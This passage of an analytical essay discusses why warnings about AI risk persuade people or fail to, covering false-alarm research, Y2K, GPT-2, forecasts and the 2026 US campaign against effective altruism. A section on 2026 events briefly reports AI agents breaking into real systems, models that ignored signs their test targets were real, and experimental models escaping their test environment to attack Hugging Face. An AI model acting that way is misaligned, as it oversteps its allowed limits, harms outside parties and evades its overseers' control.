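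These explanations are plausible, but most of the evidence for them comes from research on other subjects. Trippenbach and his colleagues acknowledge that they have no direct experimental evidence that avoiding thoughts of death, or the self-reference effect, explains how people respond to warnings about AI.

### A warning that worked without victims

Biologists faced most of the same obstacles in the early 1970s, when they learned to splice DNA from one organism into another. Some feared they might create a dangerous new microbe. Nobody had fallen ill, the technique was new, and the public had to take the experts' word for the danger. Yet in July 1974 Paul Berg and ten other scientists publicly asked colleagues to postpone certain experiments, and researchers largely complied. In February 1975 scientists met at Asilomar in California to agree on precautions, and in 1976 the US National Institutes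 of Health issued rules for the research it funded.

Much of the public alarm came after the scientists' pause, which led people in Cambridge, Massachusetts, to think there was something to fear. At city council hearings in 1976 on Harvard's plans for a new laboratory, the mayor invoked Frankenstein. The city halted the riskier work for several months, until a panel of residents recommended letting it continue with safeguards.

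The scientists who warned about DNA research were doing the experiments themselves, so they did not need a mass movement. They were few, many depended on the same public funder, and a short delay did them little harm. AI companies compete for enormous revenues, and no single funder can set conditions for all of them. They carried on despite the pause letter. Public pressure therefore matters more for AI than it did for DNA, although it is hard to create.

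### Is fear of AI a panic?

Sceptics see warnings about AI as the latest in a long series of false alarms. *AI and Rumors of Impending Doom*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, says the earlier panics all proved mistaken, and cites a 1964 article in *The New Republic* that announced an age of famine, when what followed was an age of obesity. Palladium's *The Lifecycle of an Apocalypse* (2026) adds nuclear war, pollution and global warming to the list, and asks why so many people are always convinced that technology is about to destroy civilisation.

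Others object to how the fear spreads. *The AI Technopanic and Its Effects* blames news coverage for increasing the fear, and warns that extreme rhetoric can lead to rules that stop useful inventions. It also objects that existential risk gets most of the attention, but research has found that journalists focus mostly on more tangible harms, such as misinformation. Techdirt's *The AI Doomers' Playbook* says the pause letter offered speculative assumptions and no evidence of an unprecedented danger.

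Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026) give the most detailed academic version of the sceptics' case. They reviewed 81 peer-reviewed papers on existential risk from AI and found many bold claims with little support, and little about the companies, infrastructure and politics that any future AI would depend on. Some of the papers linked the loss of control to machines becoming conscious. The reviewers think doomsday scenarios work like hype, because speculation about what might happen quickly turns into a demand for action now.

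This is a fair criticism of those papers, but the main argument about losing control requires only a capable system with the wrong goal, not a conscious one. Bareis and colleagues also note that most of the debate takes place outside peer-reviewed journals, so their sample leaves out much of the case they are judging. They searched for papers in September 2024, well before AI agents broke into real companies. They credit Andreessen with helping to bring existential risk to the centre of American policy, although he is one of the loudest opponents of slowing AI down.

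A history of false alarms is a reason to start out doubtful, and it may also make people trust later warnings less. But it can't show that this particular warning is false, and Palladium accepts that people should judge each prediction separately, on its own reasoning. A list of past predictions of human extinction also couldn't include one that came true, because nobody would be left to compile it.

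Fear of AI also fits Cohen's description badly. Experts and politicians don't broadly agree about it, the companies being accused are among the richest in the world, and it has lasted for years. Garland thinks many modern controversies are closer to culture wars, in which the accused have the means to fight back. Cohen hesitates to call scares like the one over mad cow disease *moral* panics, because they are mainly about technical risks. The dispute over AI is also partly about technical risk, though it becomes moral when people accuse companies of gambling with everyone's lives.

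Exaggeration is the most important sign of a moral panic and the hardest to establish. Anyone can compare newspaper reports of a riot with the number of broken deckchairs, but as Garland points out, disputes about proportion are hard to settle when they concern the size of a potential threat. A critic who calls fear of AI exaggerated has already decided that the danger is small, so the label can't be used to argue that the danger is small. Garland mentions Philip Jenkins, who had written several books about moral panics and set out to debunk fears about child pornography online. After investigating, Jenkins concluded that the problem was real and that people had neglected it.

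The cascade theory fits better, at least for some of the people involved. Kuran and Sunstein describe local cascades that stay within one group, such as a core of activists, and AI safety researchers who learned their views from one another may be an example. But calm can spread the same way. A computer scientist who dismisses the danger because respected colleagues do is also relying on people who may never have assessed it for themselves. Most of the AI experts surveyed in 2025 had never heard of instrumental convergence, so worried or not, they had formed their opinions without knowing one of the main arguments by name.

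## Whether warnings that do not come true cost trust

Sceptics who list past predictions of doom tend to assume that each failure makes the next warning harder to believe. The false-alarm effect, or cry-wolf effect, is the loss of trust in a source after an event it warned of does not happen. Researchers have studied it mainly through weather warnings, because forecasters issue thousands of them and anyone can check whether the storm came.

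### Tornado warnings

About three in four American tornado warnings are false alarms, but the share varies from place to place. Simmons and Sutter (2009) used this variation to study tornadoes from 1986 to 2004 in *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties*. They estimated that, other things being equal, a tornado would kill 12–29% more people and injure 14–32% more where the share was one standard deviation higher (roughly the typical gap between an area and the average). But they did not observe whether people had ignored the warnings.

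In *Tornadoes, Social Science, and the False Alarm Effect*, Trainor, Nagele and colleagues (2015) telephoned 804 people within a month of 17 tornadoes or tornado scares and asked what they had done. Only 11% of the households sampled took part. The odds that someone took any protective action were about 18% lower for every ten-percentage-point increase in their county's false-alarm ratio. Yet most respondents believed that false alarms were rare in their area, and the actual ratio did not predict their beliefs once the researchers controlled for other factors. People may learn from their neighbours to ignore sirens without counting false alarms themselves, or the counties may differ in some way the researchers didn't measure.

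A larger study, *Cry Wolf Effect?* (Lim, Liu and Egnoto, 2019), found no such effect. It surveyed 4,162 people in the south-eastern United States, who guessed on average that 39% of local warnings were false alarms. The real figure was about 88%, and it did not predict whether people had acted on a warning. Those who thought false alarms were common were slightly more likely to have acted, perhaps because people who follow warnings closely also notice the false ones. But *Emotional responses and perceptions of false alarms in flood warnings*, a study of 997 residents of Kyushu, Japan, found that people who thought false alarms were common were less likely to evacuate. This was less true of those who felt pleased or relieved when a flood didn't come.

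### Icy roads

An experiment can show whether false alarms cause people to ignore warnings, which surveys can't. In *The Cry Wolf Effect and Weather‐Related Decision Making*, LeClerc and Joslyn (2015) had students play the manager of a road-maintenance company. LeClerc (2014) gives the details in *Communicating Weather and Climate Uncertainty*. On each of 60 nights, a student could spend $1,000 of pretend money on salting the roads or risk losing $5,000 if the roads froze, so salting was worthwhile whenever the chance of freezing was above 20%. Most of the students received advice from a computer. The researchers varied how high the chance of freezing had to be before the computer recommended salting, which changed how often it gave false alarms.

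| Chance of freezing at which the computer advised salt | False alarms, as a share of its warnings | Freezing nights it missed, out of 18 | Trust, out of 6 | Compliance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 68% | 0 | 2.33 | 1.05 |
| 20% | 64% | 2 | 2.63 | 1.16 |
| 30% | 60% | 6 | 2.74 | 1.17 |
| 40% | 53% | 11 | 2.76 | 1.00 |

A compliance score of 1.00 means that the advice did not change what students did. Students trusted the computer more when it raised fewer false alarms, but its advice influenced them least when it raised the fewest, perhaps because it was then missing most of the freezing nights. Cutting false alarms from 64% to 60% had no significant effect on students who saw only the advice. Telling students the probability of freezing helped more, raising compliance from 1.11 to 1.20 at the 20% threshold.

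The experiment tested only a narrow range of false-alarm rates, and nobody in it was in danger. It therefore provides little evidence about how people respond when every warning so far has been false, as with warnings of human extinction.

### Losing faith in the messenger

People can lose trust in whoever gives a warning and still take the danger seriously. In 1996 the governor of South Carolina ordered people to leave the coast because of Hurricane Bertha and again, weeks later, because of Hurricane Fran. Both storms came ashore in North Carolina instead. *Crying Wolf* (Dow, 1998) describes interviews with residents less than two weeks after Fran. Bertha had been a false alarm for them, but 60% had left for Fran, a stronger storm, compared with 42% for Bertha. Few said they had stayed because of earlier false alarms. But residents relied much more on the Weather Channel than on officials,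 and Dow thought the officials' credibility had suffered.

Warnings can also wear people out even if they are accurate. *Public response to government alerts saves lives during Russian invasion of Ukraine* (Van Dijcke, Wright and Polyak, 2023) examines how people responded to more than 3,000 alerts. An earlier version of the study, *Civil response to government alerts declines during Russian invasion of Ukraine*, found that people reacted less as the war went on, and that the accuracy of the alerts did not explain the decline. The researchers estimate that 8–15% of civilian casualties in the later periods could have been avoided if people had kept responding as they had at first. People could likewise tire of warnings about AI that campaigners repeat for years, even if no prediction fails.

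### How much trust a false alarm should cost

Losing some trust after a false alarm is reasonable, but one false alarm is usually weak evidence. Suppose a listener thinks a warner is equally likely to be sound or alarmist. When a sound warner speaks up, the true risk is 10%. When an alarmist does, it is 0.1%. If nothing happens, the listener should compare how likely that was in each case:

(0.5 × 0.9) / (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.999) ≈ 47%

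If a listener is 50% confident that a warner is sound, one warning that doesn't come true should lower that confidence only to about 47%, because even when the warner is sound, the disaster fails to happen nine times in ten. Repeated warnings that don't come true lower it further.

| Warnings followed by nothing | Belief that the warner is sound | Risk to assume at the next warning |
|---|---|---|
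| 0 | 50% | 5.1% |
| 1 | 47% | 4.8% |
| 5 | 37% | 3.8% |
| 10 | 26% | 2.7% |
| 20 | 11% | 1.2% |
| 50 | 0.5% | 0.2% |

After ten false alarms, the listener should still assume a 2.7% risk, which is enough to justify a small precaution against a terrible outcome. If the twenty-first warning came true after twenty false alarms, it would restore most of the lost trust, and the listener's belief that the warner is sound should rise from 11% to about 93%.

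Overconfidence loses much more trust. If a sound warner's warnings implied a 90% risk instead of 10%, one warning that doesn't come true should cut the listener's belief that the warner is sound from 50% to 9%.

The table assumes that each warning concerns a separate event. A warning repeated ten times still counts as only one test, and a 2015 warning of a catastrophe by 2050 can't be counted as false until that date has passed.

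### The prevention paradox

The calculation also assumes that the warning doesn't change what happens. In the prevention paradox, a successful warning looks like a false one because people took precautions and the disaster never came. (The epidemiologist Geoffrey Rose had earlier used the name for a different problem in public health.) If precautions always worked, the disaster would never come whether the warner was sound or alarmist, so the listener should stay at 50% no matter how many quiet years passed.

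People who give warnings can also use the paradox as an excuse. In June 2026 Wellington, New Zealand, declared an emergency over huge waves, and hundreds of people evacuated. The damage was limited, and some people called the warning an overreaction. Eaves, Dyer and Renwick (2026), in *As communities face more frequent hazard warnings, we need better systems*, point out that sound precautions can look like overreaction when damage is avoided or the hazard turns out milder than forecast. The evacuation could protect people but not their houses, so it doesn't explain why the flooding was limited. Eaves and colleagues recommend public reviews after each event, which would help people tell a prevented disaster from a lucky escape or a bad forecast.

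### What the year-2000 repairs achieved

The year-2000 computer bug is the standard example of the paradox. Many programs stored years as two digits, so they could treat 2000 as 1900. Governments and companies spent heavily on repairs, and the new year brought few serious failures. The Conversation's *If you think the millennium bug was a hoax* puts the cost at about $300 billion. The CFO's *Y2K aftermath* (2000) puts it at nearly £400 billion, roughly twice as much.

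The Y2K bug was real, and at a hospital in Sheffield, England, it made a computer miscalculate mothers' ages. As a result, staff told more than 150 pregnant women the wrong risk of having a baby with Down's syndrome. The US Senate committee on the problem subtitled its final report, *Y2K Aftermath* (2000), "Crisis Averted". But its members had spent years urging people to act, so they had a reason to say the repairs had worked.

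The best argument that much of the Y2K money was wasted is that South Korea and Russia spent little compared with the United States and had few problems. In *The Y2K scare*, the economist Quiggin (2005) concluded that most of the spending was unproductive or at least misdirected.

Defenders of the repairs have several replies. The CFO argued that poorer countries depended less on computers and were more used to coping with failures. Countries that started late could benefit from corrected software others had paid to develop. Some failures may also have stayed hidden. Deseret News' *Bennett disbands panel on Y2K bug* quotes the Senate committee's chairman saying that many people abroad were "simply embarrassed about their Y2K problems" and didn't talk about them.

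These replies explain why doing little was safer than it looked, but they don't show that every dollar elsewhere was well spent. Repairing a bank's main records was probably worthwhile, but checking every office machine probably wasn't. Nobody knows what share of the money prevented a serious failure, because nobody compared organisations that differed only in whether they made the repairs.

### GPT-2 and the pause letter

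In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model that wrote unusually fluent text for its time. It withheld the full version because it feared people would use it for fake news, impersonation and spam, and released progressively larger versions over nine months. When it published the full model that November, it said it had seen "no strong evidence of misuse so far". Headlines had called the model too dangerous to release, and critics still cite the warning as a false alarm.

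Two recent graduates rebuilt the model and published their version in August 2019, and no wave of fake news followed that release either. This weakens the argument that OpenAI's caution had prevented misuse, and suggests that the model was less dangerous than OpenAI feared. The warning was more accurate about the kind of harm than about when it would happen. In 2024 OpenAI reported that covert influence campaigns linked to Russia, China, Iran and Israel had used its much stronger models, though the campaigns hadn't attracted much of an audience.

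The 2023 pause letter is harder to judge because it gave no dates for the harms it warned about. No company agreed to the six-month pause, and no catastrophe followed. But nobody released a model clearly stronger than GPT-4 in those six months, so that period was a weak test of its warnings.

### Forecasts with dates

In April 2025 Daniel Kokotajlo and four co-authors published *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI takes over AI research in 2027 and, in one of its two endings, later kills nearly everyone. Kokotajlo's median forecast had already moved to 2028 by the time it came out. In January 2026 *The Guardian* reported that the group now expected superintelligence around 2034. Critics treated the scenario as a failed prediction although 2027 had not yet arrived.

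Some forecasts about AI have also moved earlier. In a 2022 survey by Katja Grace and colleagues, AI researchers' combined forecast gave a 50% chance that machines would outperform people at every task by 2060. A year later, that date had moved to 2047. Someone who remembers only the forecasts that proved too early will think people who warn about AI are more alarmist than they are.

### What the events of 2026 bore out

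Some warnings have come true. In *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016), Dario Amodei, Chris Olah and colleagues warned that AI systems might do damage while pursuing their assigned tasks, as when a cleaning robot knocks over a vase because that is the quickest way across a room. The break-ins by OpenAI's agents came ten years later. Anthropic's "An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents" (September 2026) describes four more cases, in which the company's own models broke into real systems during security tests. Testers had told the models they were in a simulation, but a configuration mistake had given the models internet access. The models discounted signs that their targets were real and carried on. Anthropic judged this reckless but found no attempt to hide it.

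These events should raise trust in people who warned that capable agents would overstep their limits, but they are weak evidence about the chance of extinction. Someone who puts that chance at 1% and someone who puts it at 50% could both have expected agents to break into computers.

Nobody has measured whether the warning about GPT-2, or any later false alarm, made people trust warnings about AI less. The American public grew more worried about AI in the year after the pause letter, so if false alarms did reduce trust, other influences outweighed that effect.

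### Should advocates give dates and probabilities?

Research on forecasts gives advocates some reason to state probabilities. *Cry Wolf or Equivocate?* found that forecasts with probabilities persuaded more people to take precautions than flat recommendations did. Flat recommendations implied false certainty, which made them more vulnerable to the cry-wolf effect. *Socio-economic value of data-driven eruption forecasts* argues that people stop complying mainly when they take alerts as yes-or-no predictions that keep failing. It suggests presenting them as signs of raised risk, as fire-danger ratings do.

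By contrast, nobody can check probabilities of extinction against thousands of past cases. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued in 2024 that such estimates are too unreliable to guide policy, and that putting a number on a guess makes it look like knowledge. Their reasons were that there are no comparable past events and no accepted theory to calculate from, and that a forecaster who does well on ordinary questions may have no skill at judging very rare ones.

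Giving a date adds another risk, because people remember the date and forget the uncertainty around it. The *AI 2027* team gave probabilities and explained their reasoning, but people will associate them with the year in the title whatever happens. In their 2025 book, Yudkowsky and Soares avoid naming a year. They argue that an outcome can be easier to predict than its timing, just as anyone can predict that an ice cube in hot water will melt without knowing where each molecule will go. This spares them the embarrassment of a missed date, but a warning with no date can never be proved wrong, so the passing years don't help listeners judge the people who gave it.

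Advocates can avoid this by making dated predictions about smaller events. In 2022 Yudkowsky and Paul Christiano, another AI safety researcher, recorded their odds that an AI would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. Christiano said 8% and Yudkowsky at least 16%. In July 2025 OpenAI and Google DeepMind announced that their systems had done so. A listener who had trusted the two men equally should now favour Yudkowsky's judgement of the speed of AI progress by about two to one. The result doesn't show who is right about the danger, but a dozen such forecasts on how AI systems behave, such as whether they resist being switched off, would give listeners a record to judge before any catastrophe.

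## When a government attacks the people who warn

In September 2026, senior American officials said that warnings about AI came from effective altruists, and that effective altruism was dystopian and at odds with Americanism. This offered the public a quicker way to judge the warnings than checking the evidence for them, or the record and interests of the people giving them.

### Labels and sources

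Discrediting by label means answering a claim by tying it to a disliked group. This gives listeners no reason to think that the claim is false, or that the speaker would make it even if it were false. Legitimate questioning of a source does give evidence that the speaker would make the claim even if it were false, for example by showing that a man who warns of fires sells smoke alarms. Pointing out that he is a vegan gives listeners no reason to doubt his warning, even if they dislike vegans.

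A rough test of such a criticism is whether it still gives a reason for doubt without the group's name. "This charity holds Anthropic shares and is praising Anthropic" does, because the shares are a financial interest whether or not the charity belongs to a movement. "Effective altruists are praising Anthropic" gives no reason for doubt unless someone adds one.

Writers often mix labels with claims that readers can check. Wilcox (2026), in *Claude’s cultish creators see AI doom — and a big opening in DC*, uses the label "cultish" in the headline, but he also accuses Anthropic of a years-long campaign to rig the industry's rules in its own favour, which readers can test against the company's lobbying. Strom (2026), in *Sam Bankman-Fried Is the Spiritual (and Financial) Godfather of Anthropic AI*, has a point about the money, since FTX did invest in the company, but the word "spiritual" only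 ties Anthropic to Bankman-Fried's disgrace.

*How Effective Altruists Coordinated the AI Slowdown Narrative* (Wang, 2026), published in a Stanford student newspaper, came closer to real source criticism. It alleges a premeditated effort to win public support for a government-mandated slowdown, run through political action committees, philanthropies, research nonprofits and advocacy groups. If that is right, those groups are not independent voices, but planning a campaign does not make its claims wrong.

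Model Republic's *Who paid right-wing influencers to promote Nvidia chip sales to China?* reports that companies or political groups have probably paid more than 80 influencers on X to promote articles, most of which favour the AI industry and some of which attack "AI doomers". Most of the posts did not disclose payment. One that did named Build American AI, a group connected to OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and the investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz. Model Republic belongs to a watchdog that campaigns against AI companies' misconduct, so it is not neutral, but it published its data for others to check.

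### From February to September

On 27 February 2026, more than six months before the main campaign, Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, accused Anthropic of using the "sanctimonious rhetoric" of effective altruism to "strong arm the United States military into submission". The company had refused to let the Pentagon use its AI for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons. The dispute was about who decides how an army may use a product, and neither of Anthropic's two limits concerned extinction. Nolan and Forlini quote Hegseth's accusation next to remarks from mid-September, which makes it look like part of the later campaign.

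In May, the White House considered reviewing the most advanced AI models before release because Anthropic's Mythos model, which is unusually good at hacking, had alarmed officials. According to Basu (2026), in *The All-In-ification of Trump's AI agenda*, Trump weakened the plan after David Sacks and industry leaders argued that a 90-day review was far too long for such a fast-moving field and could slow American companies while China raced ahead.

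The September warnings came within days of one another. OpenAI had already reported that experimental models had escaped their test environment and attacked Hugging Face, and by 9 September Jacob Coxon's reasons for leaving Anthropic were circulating widely in Washington. On Saturday 12 September, Dario Amodei called on AI companies to slow down. RTL Today's *'I am the hoax buster'* (2026) reports that Sam Altman and Elon Musk then echoed him. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind also called for a slowdown.

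Sacks and the three other investors who host the podcast "All-In" spent much of an episode presenting the alarm over Coxon as an organised campaign. Basu (2026) reports in *I am the Hoax Buster* that they suggested it was a "psyop", an attempt to manipulate opinion, linked to the coming election and to competition from open-source AI. Sacks attributes such efforts to a "Doomer Industrial Complex", which he describes as a well-funded network that includes former Biden officials and organisations tied to EA.

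On a visit to Ireland on 13 September, Trump called people who wanted to slow AI a negative force. The next day he published six posts on his social network. He called himself "the Hoax Buster" and grouped the fear that AI would destroy humanity with climate change, the Russia investigation and his impeachments. He wrote of a "SICK conspiracy" against AI and data centres, and accused Amodei of pretending to be a "perfect little angel". He said the only guardrail AI needed was a "STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT". He also phoned Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, who was on stage at the podcast's conference, and told the audience over the speaker, "The whole thing is a hoax." Stan (2026), in *"I am the Hoax Buster," Trump says of AI safety fears*, notes that Vice President JD Vance and House Speaker Mike Johnson backed him.

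By 15 September the Pentagon had also posted "Americanism, not effective altruism" on X. According to Scribner, Emil Michael, its under secretary for research, told Fox News that EA and the push for AI safety came from a "deep-rooted ideology that is pretty dystopian". Two days later, *Behind the Trump administration's pro-AI meme campaign* (Gold, 2026) described a government social media effort that cast effective altruists as the enemy.

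| What officials and advisers said | What it offers against the warning |
|---|---|
| "Americanism, not effective altruism" | A label, with no claim about AI |
| "Pretty dystopian" | A judgement of the movement's values |
| "Doomer Industrial Complex" | Partly source criticism: the warnings may be less independent than they look |
| "Hoax" | A flat denial that the danger is real |
| A slowdown would help China | An argument about policy |

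Trump also asked when the leaders of an industry had ever wanted regulation that would "drive them into oblivion and bankruptcy". He meant this as a reason for suspicion, but people are normally easier to believe when they ask for rules that would ruin them, because they are speaking against their own interest. The idea that regulation would bankrupt these companies also contradicts Sacks, who had accused Anthropic of regulatory capture, which would mean using regulation to enrich itself.

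### The administration's own argument

The case about China does not require anyone to dislike effective altruists. It goes roughly like this:

1. The country that leads in AI will gain a large economic and military advantage.
2. The United States is ahead, but China could overtake it.
3. American rules would slow American companies and leave Chinese ones alone.
4. So a slowdown would hand the lead to China.

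The third step is the weakest. Some of those calling for a slowdown wanted an international one, which would also bind China if it agreed and other countries could check that it was complying, though both conditions would be hard to meet. Trump wrote that President Xi had "just announced" that China would do nothing to stand in AI's way, but did not say where Xi had announced it.

Someone who accepts all four steps still has to weigh losing the lead against the danger. Suppose, with invented figures, that a slowdown would cut the chance of an AI catastrophe from 5% to 4% and raise the chance of China taking the lead from 20% to 40%. The slowdown would be worthwhile if a catastrophe were more than 20 times as bad as a Chinese lead, and most people would probably say that extinction is. But if the slowdown cut the chance of catastrophe only from 0.05% to 0.04%, the catastrophe would have to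 be more than 2,000 times as bad. The argument about China is much stronger if the danger is close to a hoax, but Trump's posts gave no evidence that it is.

Officials also object to unelected ideologues setting policy. Voters elected Trump, not Amodei or the donors who fund AI safety groups. It is reasonable to be uneasy when a private company sets terms for an elected government's armed forces, even though companies are normally free to turn down a contract.

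The objection is weaker against the September warnings, because Amodei has been asking for binding rules from Congress, which voters elect. It also applies to the president's own advisers. Sacks has left his White House job, but he co-chairs the president's science council, whose members include Andreessen, Mark Zuckerberg and Sacks's fellow podcaster David Friedberg. The White House spokesman Kush Desai told Axios that Trump listens to a variety of experts and that his open line to technology leaders has widened America's lead.

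### The memo

In the week of 21 September, a memo about effective altruism began to circulate in the White House. Curi and Caputo (2026) obtained a copy and reported on it in *Trump allies open new front against Anthropic CEO over AI "doomerism"*. The memo's author claimed that the movement had "built the AI-doom pipeline" and that it ranked foreigners above citizens, shrimp above families, and hypothetical future people above the living. The author also named Dario and Daniela Amodei among those who built the EA network, and called the ties between Anthropic and the movement "The Anthropic knot".

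AFP, in an article carried by eNCA, called the document a "White House memo". Curi and Caputo report that its author is a political adviser to Trump who does not work for the White House. Their account is more credible because it is more specific and they had read the memo. People in the White House read it too, but it did not come from there. It is good evidence of what some of Trump's allies wanted him to think, but it was not a statement of government policy.

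Some of its charges are based on something true, since many effective altruists do care about foreigners, shrimp or people not yet born. But it distorts this concern when it accuses them of ranking these groups above everyone else, because counting a stranger equally with the family next door doesn't mean ranking the stranger higher.

The memo is less fair to Amodei, who had early ties to the movement but did not found it. Its author also brought up abortion, veganism, civil rights for "digital minds" and Sam Bankman-Fried without directly tying them to Amodei, but a hostile reader would make the connection. A powerful executive is hard to cast as a folk devil, and the author got around this by linking him to a small movement with odd habits.

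Sources told Curi and Caputo that Trump's allies saw Amodei as an easy foil because of his politics and his focus on safety. One senior official recalled that colleagues had advised against an earlier meeting with Trump because "Dario's a little too weird". A Democratic donor also disliked effective altruism and called its beliefs crazy and dangerous, though this donor had invested in an AI company.

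A second document appeared on 27 September, hours before Amodei was due to have dinner with Trump. Curi (2026) reports in *Amodei critics target Trump with hit piece before White House dinner* that it was not an internal White House document either, and that its origin was unclear. It imitated Trump's style and listed Amodei's "deep Democratic ties", another kind of label. But it also attacked his record by mocking a claim that AI would eliminate half of entry-level office jobs "as soon as this year". A failed prediction is a fair reason to trust a forecaster less, but this one hadn't failed. In May 2025 Amodei had said that such losses could come within one to five years, so 2026 was only the earliest date he gave.

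### What the polls can and can't show

Nolan and Forlini wrote that hostility to AI seemed to have grown since the campaign began, and cited a *Politico* poll in which 63% of Americans saw at least a moderate risk of AI destroying humanity. A single poll can't show growth, because there is no earlier figure to compare it with. The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026) reports that the polling firm Public First questioned 2,064 adults from 13 to 15 September, so some of them must have answered before Trump's posts and others afterwards.

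In the poll, many of Trump's own voters held very different views from his on AI. Among his 2024 voters, 60% saw at least a moderate risk that AI would destroy humanity, and 44% wanted to pause AI development. In the whole sample, 17% thought it almost certain that AI would destroy humanity, 20% called the risk significant and 26% called it moderate. About half believed that the AI leaders giving warnings were sincere, and 26% thought they were marketing their products.

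*Trump and AI* (2026) surveyed 1,007 likely voters on 15 and 16 September, immediately after the posts. Of those surveyed, 76% prioritized safety and 12% prioritized innovation. On Trump's handling of AI policy, 19% approved and 52% disapproved. Among Republicans, 40% approved and 18% disapproved, but 77% approved of his performance as president, so AI was a relative weakness even among them. This survey had no earlier wave either. It also asked people to choose between "safety" and "innovation" without mentioning China, which made safety easy to choose.

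Concern was still high weeks later. In Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), published on 30 September, 73% of respondents were concerned that AI could threaten human survival, and 86% supported independent safety standards. An AP-NORC poll published on 8 October found little confidence in either party to manage the technology, as reported in Fortune's *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026). But CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) found that Americans wanted to slow AI development, not stop it.

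A better comparison needs the same question at two dates. YouGov (2023) asked 20,810 adults in April 2023 how concerned they were that AI would end the human race, and 46% were at least somewhat concerned. YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* compares 2023 figures for liberals and conservatives with figures from September 2026. YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) also covers questions asked earlier in 2026 about technology in general and from 18 to 21 September about the seriousness of AI's risks.

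| Poll | Opinion | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| YouGov, 2023 | Concerned that AI could end humanity | 42% of liberals | 45% of conservatives |
| YouGov, early 2026 | Concerned that a technology will end humanity | 46% of Democrats | 37% of Republicans |
| YouGov, September 2026 | Concerned that AI could end humanity | 61% of liberals | 44% of conservatives |
| Politico, 13–15 September 2026 | AI poses at least a moderate risk of destroying humanity | 70% of Harris voters | 60% of Trump voters |
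| YouGov, 18–21 September 2026 | AI's risks are very serious | 53% of Democrats | 29% of Republicans |

Over three years, liberals became much more worried while conservatives hardly changed. Part of this gap existed before September. Clearer Thinking found no significant effect of political alignment on overall concern about AI in data from October 2025, but by early 2026 Democrats were nine points more likely than Republicans to fear that some technology would end humanity. The campaign may have widened the gap, but the 24-point difference in the last row doesn't prove it, because that question asked for a stronger opinion. Republicans who won't call a risk "very serious" may still call it moderate, as most Trump voters did.

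Basu reports that people inside AI companies worried that warnings of catastrophe would come to seem anti-Trump and that AI safety would become a test of party loyalty. The polls are more consistent with this kind of partisan split than with a national backlash against Trump.

### Why the timing proves little

Coxon's resignation, Amodei's call for a slowdown and Trump's posts all came within a week, soon after news of the Hugging Face attack. Any of these events could have frightened people. If concern rose in late September, the government's attack on the movement might have added to the rise, had no effect or kept it smaller.

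An average can also hide two opposite effects. Suppose the attack made Democrats five points more worried and Republicans five points less. With equal numbers of each, the national average would stay the same even though many people had changed their minds. Conservatives had not grown more worried since 2023. The administration's campaign might have kept them from growing more worried along with everyone else, but it was only a few days old, so it can't explain why their concern stayed flat for three years.

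An experiment could separate these possibilities. Researchers could show Trump's posts or the Pentagon's slogan to a random half of a sample, ask everyone in it how dangerous AI is, and compare the answers by party. The next best method would be to ask the same question again of people who answered it in August.

It is easier to show that the campaign drew attention to EA. Axios and Fortune published explainers in September, and *The Economist*'s cover followed in October. The *New York Post* called it a "wacky cult" and the Daily Caller "The AI Doomsday Cartel". AFP attributes the attention to both the AI warnings and the government's criticism, so some of it would have come without the campaign. More coverage also does not mean more support, and even a jump in Google searches would be hard to interpret, because people may look up EA to join it or to mock it.

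### How the movement answered

Anthropic distanced itself from effective altruism. Amanda Askell, a philosopher who helps to write the principles for Claude's behaviour, has said that it is "not a theme of the organization". The Centre for Effective Altruism instead decided to explain itself more. Its head, Zachary Robinson, told AFP that the movement's ideas were "just strange enough" for people to honestly misinterpret them, and that it could better describe how it handles hard trade-offs. He saw the scrutiny as a chance to be more open, because "people are curious to learn about us now".

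The movement has no leader or official spokesperson. Sjir Hoeijmakers, who runs Giving What We Can, thinks this is good, although it means "sometimes the story doesn't get told". Others may then tell it instead. Peter Singer's defence in October was one philosopher's view, and plenty of members would disagree with parts of it.

Openness probably suits the Centre, because most Americans like EA when they read a neutral description of it, and so few had heard of it that many were forming a first impression. For people who want to warn about AI, though, defending EA has a drawback, since an advocate who spends ten minutes explaining bednets has accepted that the argument is about effective altruists. Robinson himself insisted that it would be false to say "EA is AI safety". The more direct reply to a label is to point to the evidence, such as the break-ins by AI agents, and leave the movement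 out of it.

### The midterms

Before the elections on 3 November, Sacks endorsed an operation with more than $100 million to promote Trump's AI agenda and punish candidates who favoured tougher rules. Democrats won both houses of Congress by wide margins. "What the blue tsunami means for AI policy" (Transformer, November 2026) judged that the AI industry's campaign groups had done poorly and pro-safety groups well. Transformer's founder is not a neutral observer, since he once handled communications for the Centre for Effective Altruism, but his newsletter also concluded that AI did not seem to have decided votes outside some local races and ballot measures.

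The second finding limits what can be concluded from the first. In a Democratic landslide, a group that backed mostly Democrats would look successful whatever its views on AI. Groups also choose whom to support, and if one gives to 20 candidates in safe seats, nearly all of them will probably win. A better test would be close races in which candidates of the same party disagreed about AI, such as primaries.

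"The 2026 Midterms and AI" (WilmerHale, November 2026) reports that candidates of both parties campaigned on lost jobs, children's use of chatbots, and electricity bills that they blamed on data centres. The election was therefore not a vote on whether the risk of extinction is a hoax. The results do show that $100 million and a president's scorn were not enough to make AI regulation a losing cause. In Transformer's view, strong legislation has become much more likely. Trump would still have to sign it unless two thirds of each house voted to override his veto, so his opinion of the warnings may matter more than the public's.

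### What Britain and China said

On 30 November the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, voiced the fear that Trump had dismissed. He warned that a tipping point could be near at which AI improves itself without human direction, and called on nations to agree that humans must always keep control of it. In the speech, which the UK Prime Minister's Office (November 2026) published as "We need to draw a line in the sand - humans must remain in control of AI", he promised a new Cabinet committee and an international agreement through Britain's presidency of the G20 in 2027. Burnham wants those principles agreed before any British AI law, so the speech has so far placed little burden on the industry.

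On 13 September, the day before Trump's posts, China's minister of state security, Chen Yixin, wrote that AI endangered national security. He feared foreign powers using it to threaten social order, and he singled out the hacking abilities of American models. But he also called AI "the main battleground for global technological competition", which supports Trump's view that the two countries are in a race.

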